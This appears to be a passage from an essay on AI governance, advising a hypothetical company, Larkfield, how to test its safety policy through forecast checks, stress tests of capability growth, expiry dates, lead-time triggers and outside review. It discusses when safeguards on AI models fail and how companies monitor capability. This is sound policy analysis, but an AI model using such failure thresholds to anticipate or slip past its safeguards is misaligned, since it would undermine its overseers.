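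Larkfield's staff estimate a 15 per cent chance that AI passes Level 3 within two years. To check this, they could search the company's old documents for statements that models would not be able to do something within two years. If nine out of 12 such statements proved wrong, 15 per cent looks much too low. They should count every statement they find, because people remember the embarrassing ones best. The method can also raise a false alarm by treating a limit as just another bad guess when it has a real cause, like the cost and noise that stopped Concorde.

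A stress test doesn't need a forecast. Larkfield could take METR's time horizon of 27 hours, suppose that it becomes 270, and ask which safeguards would still work. At the current pace, the horizon would reach 270 hours in about a year. If every safeguard fails at that level, the result is alarming but not very useful, so the staff should also try two, four and eight times the present horizon to see which safeguard fails first.

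Such tests can mislead. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the European Banking Authority's stress test, but governments had to rescue it that October. The test measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses, while Dexia's immediate problem was a shortage of short-term funding. Larkfield could make the same mistake if it multiplied the length of the tasks a model can do but forgot to multiply the number of copies.

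An expiry date is useful even if nobody has foreseen what will go wrong. Like a safety case, Larkfield's policy would name the models it covers and lapse after a fixed time, so staff couldn't go on applying Level 3 rules to everything above Level 3. The danger is that the policy would be renewed automatically. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress did debate the matter, so the renewal wasn't purely automatic, but it shows that an expiry date doesn't guarantee a rule will lapse. Larkfield could make renewal harder by requiring new test results and the signature of someone who doesn't depend on sales.

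A lead-time trigger starts work on a new safeguard early enough to finish before the present one fails, just as a shop that waits three weeks for deliveries reorders while it still has three weeks of stock. Suppose Larkfield needs six months to build a safeguard and tests its models every two months. It might then have to allow for eight months of growth in capability, which at METR's pace is a factor of 4.7. Larkfield should therefore start work when capability reaches about a fifth of the level at which the present safeguard fails. If growth were half as fast, the company could wait until capability was nearly half that level.

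A trigger is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, which was the problem with Anthropic's sixfold buffer. Early triggers also produce false alarms. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and Larkfield runs six tests a year, it will have at least one false alarm in about a quarter of years. That is tolerable if the trigger only starts work on a safeguard, but much less so if it stops all sales. The response also needs a budget agreed in advance. Without one, managers can respond to a warning as TEPCO's did, by asking for more research.

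Outside review has the best record of finding this kind of problem in AI companies' documents. In its main objection to Anthropic's first Risk Report, about a speed-up in research short of full automation, METR identified something very close to a hidden limit that insiders had either missed or not thought worth writing down. The objection was public, so the report's readers could judge it for themselves.

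However, review is slow, as METR's reviews of the August report showed. Reviewers also depend on the company for access, which could make them too lenient. A company may also redact the material that reviewers found most informative, as Anthropic did in October.

Larkfield could invite a reviewer to its pre-mortem and let that person publish whether the staff considered a model above Level 3 and whether the company later made the amendments it had agreed on. Larkfield could keep the list of weaknesses private so that a thief would learn nothing from it.
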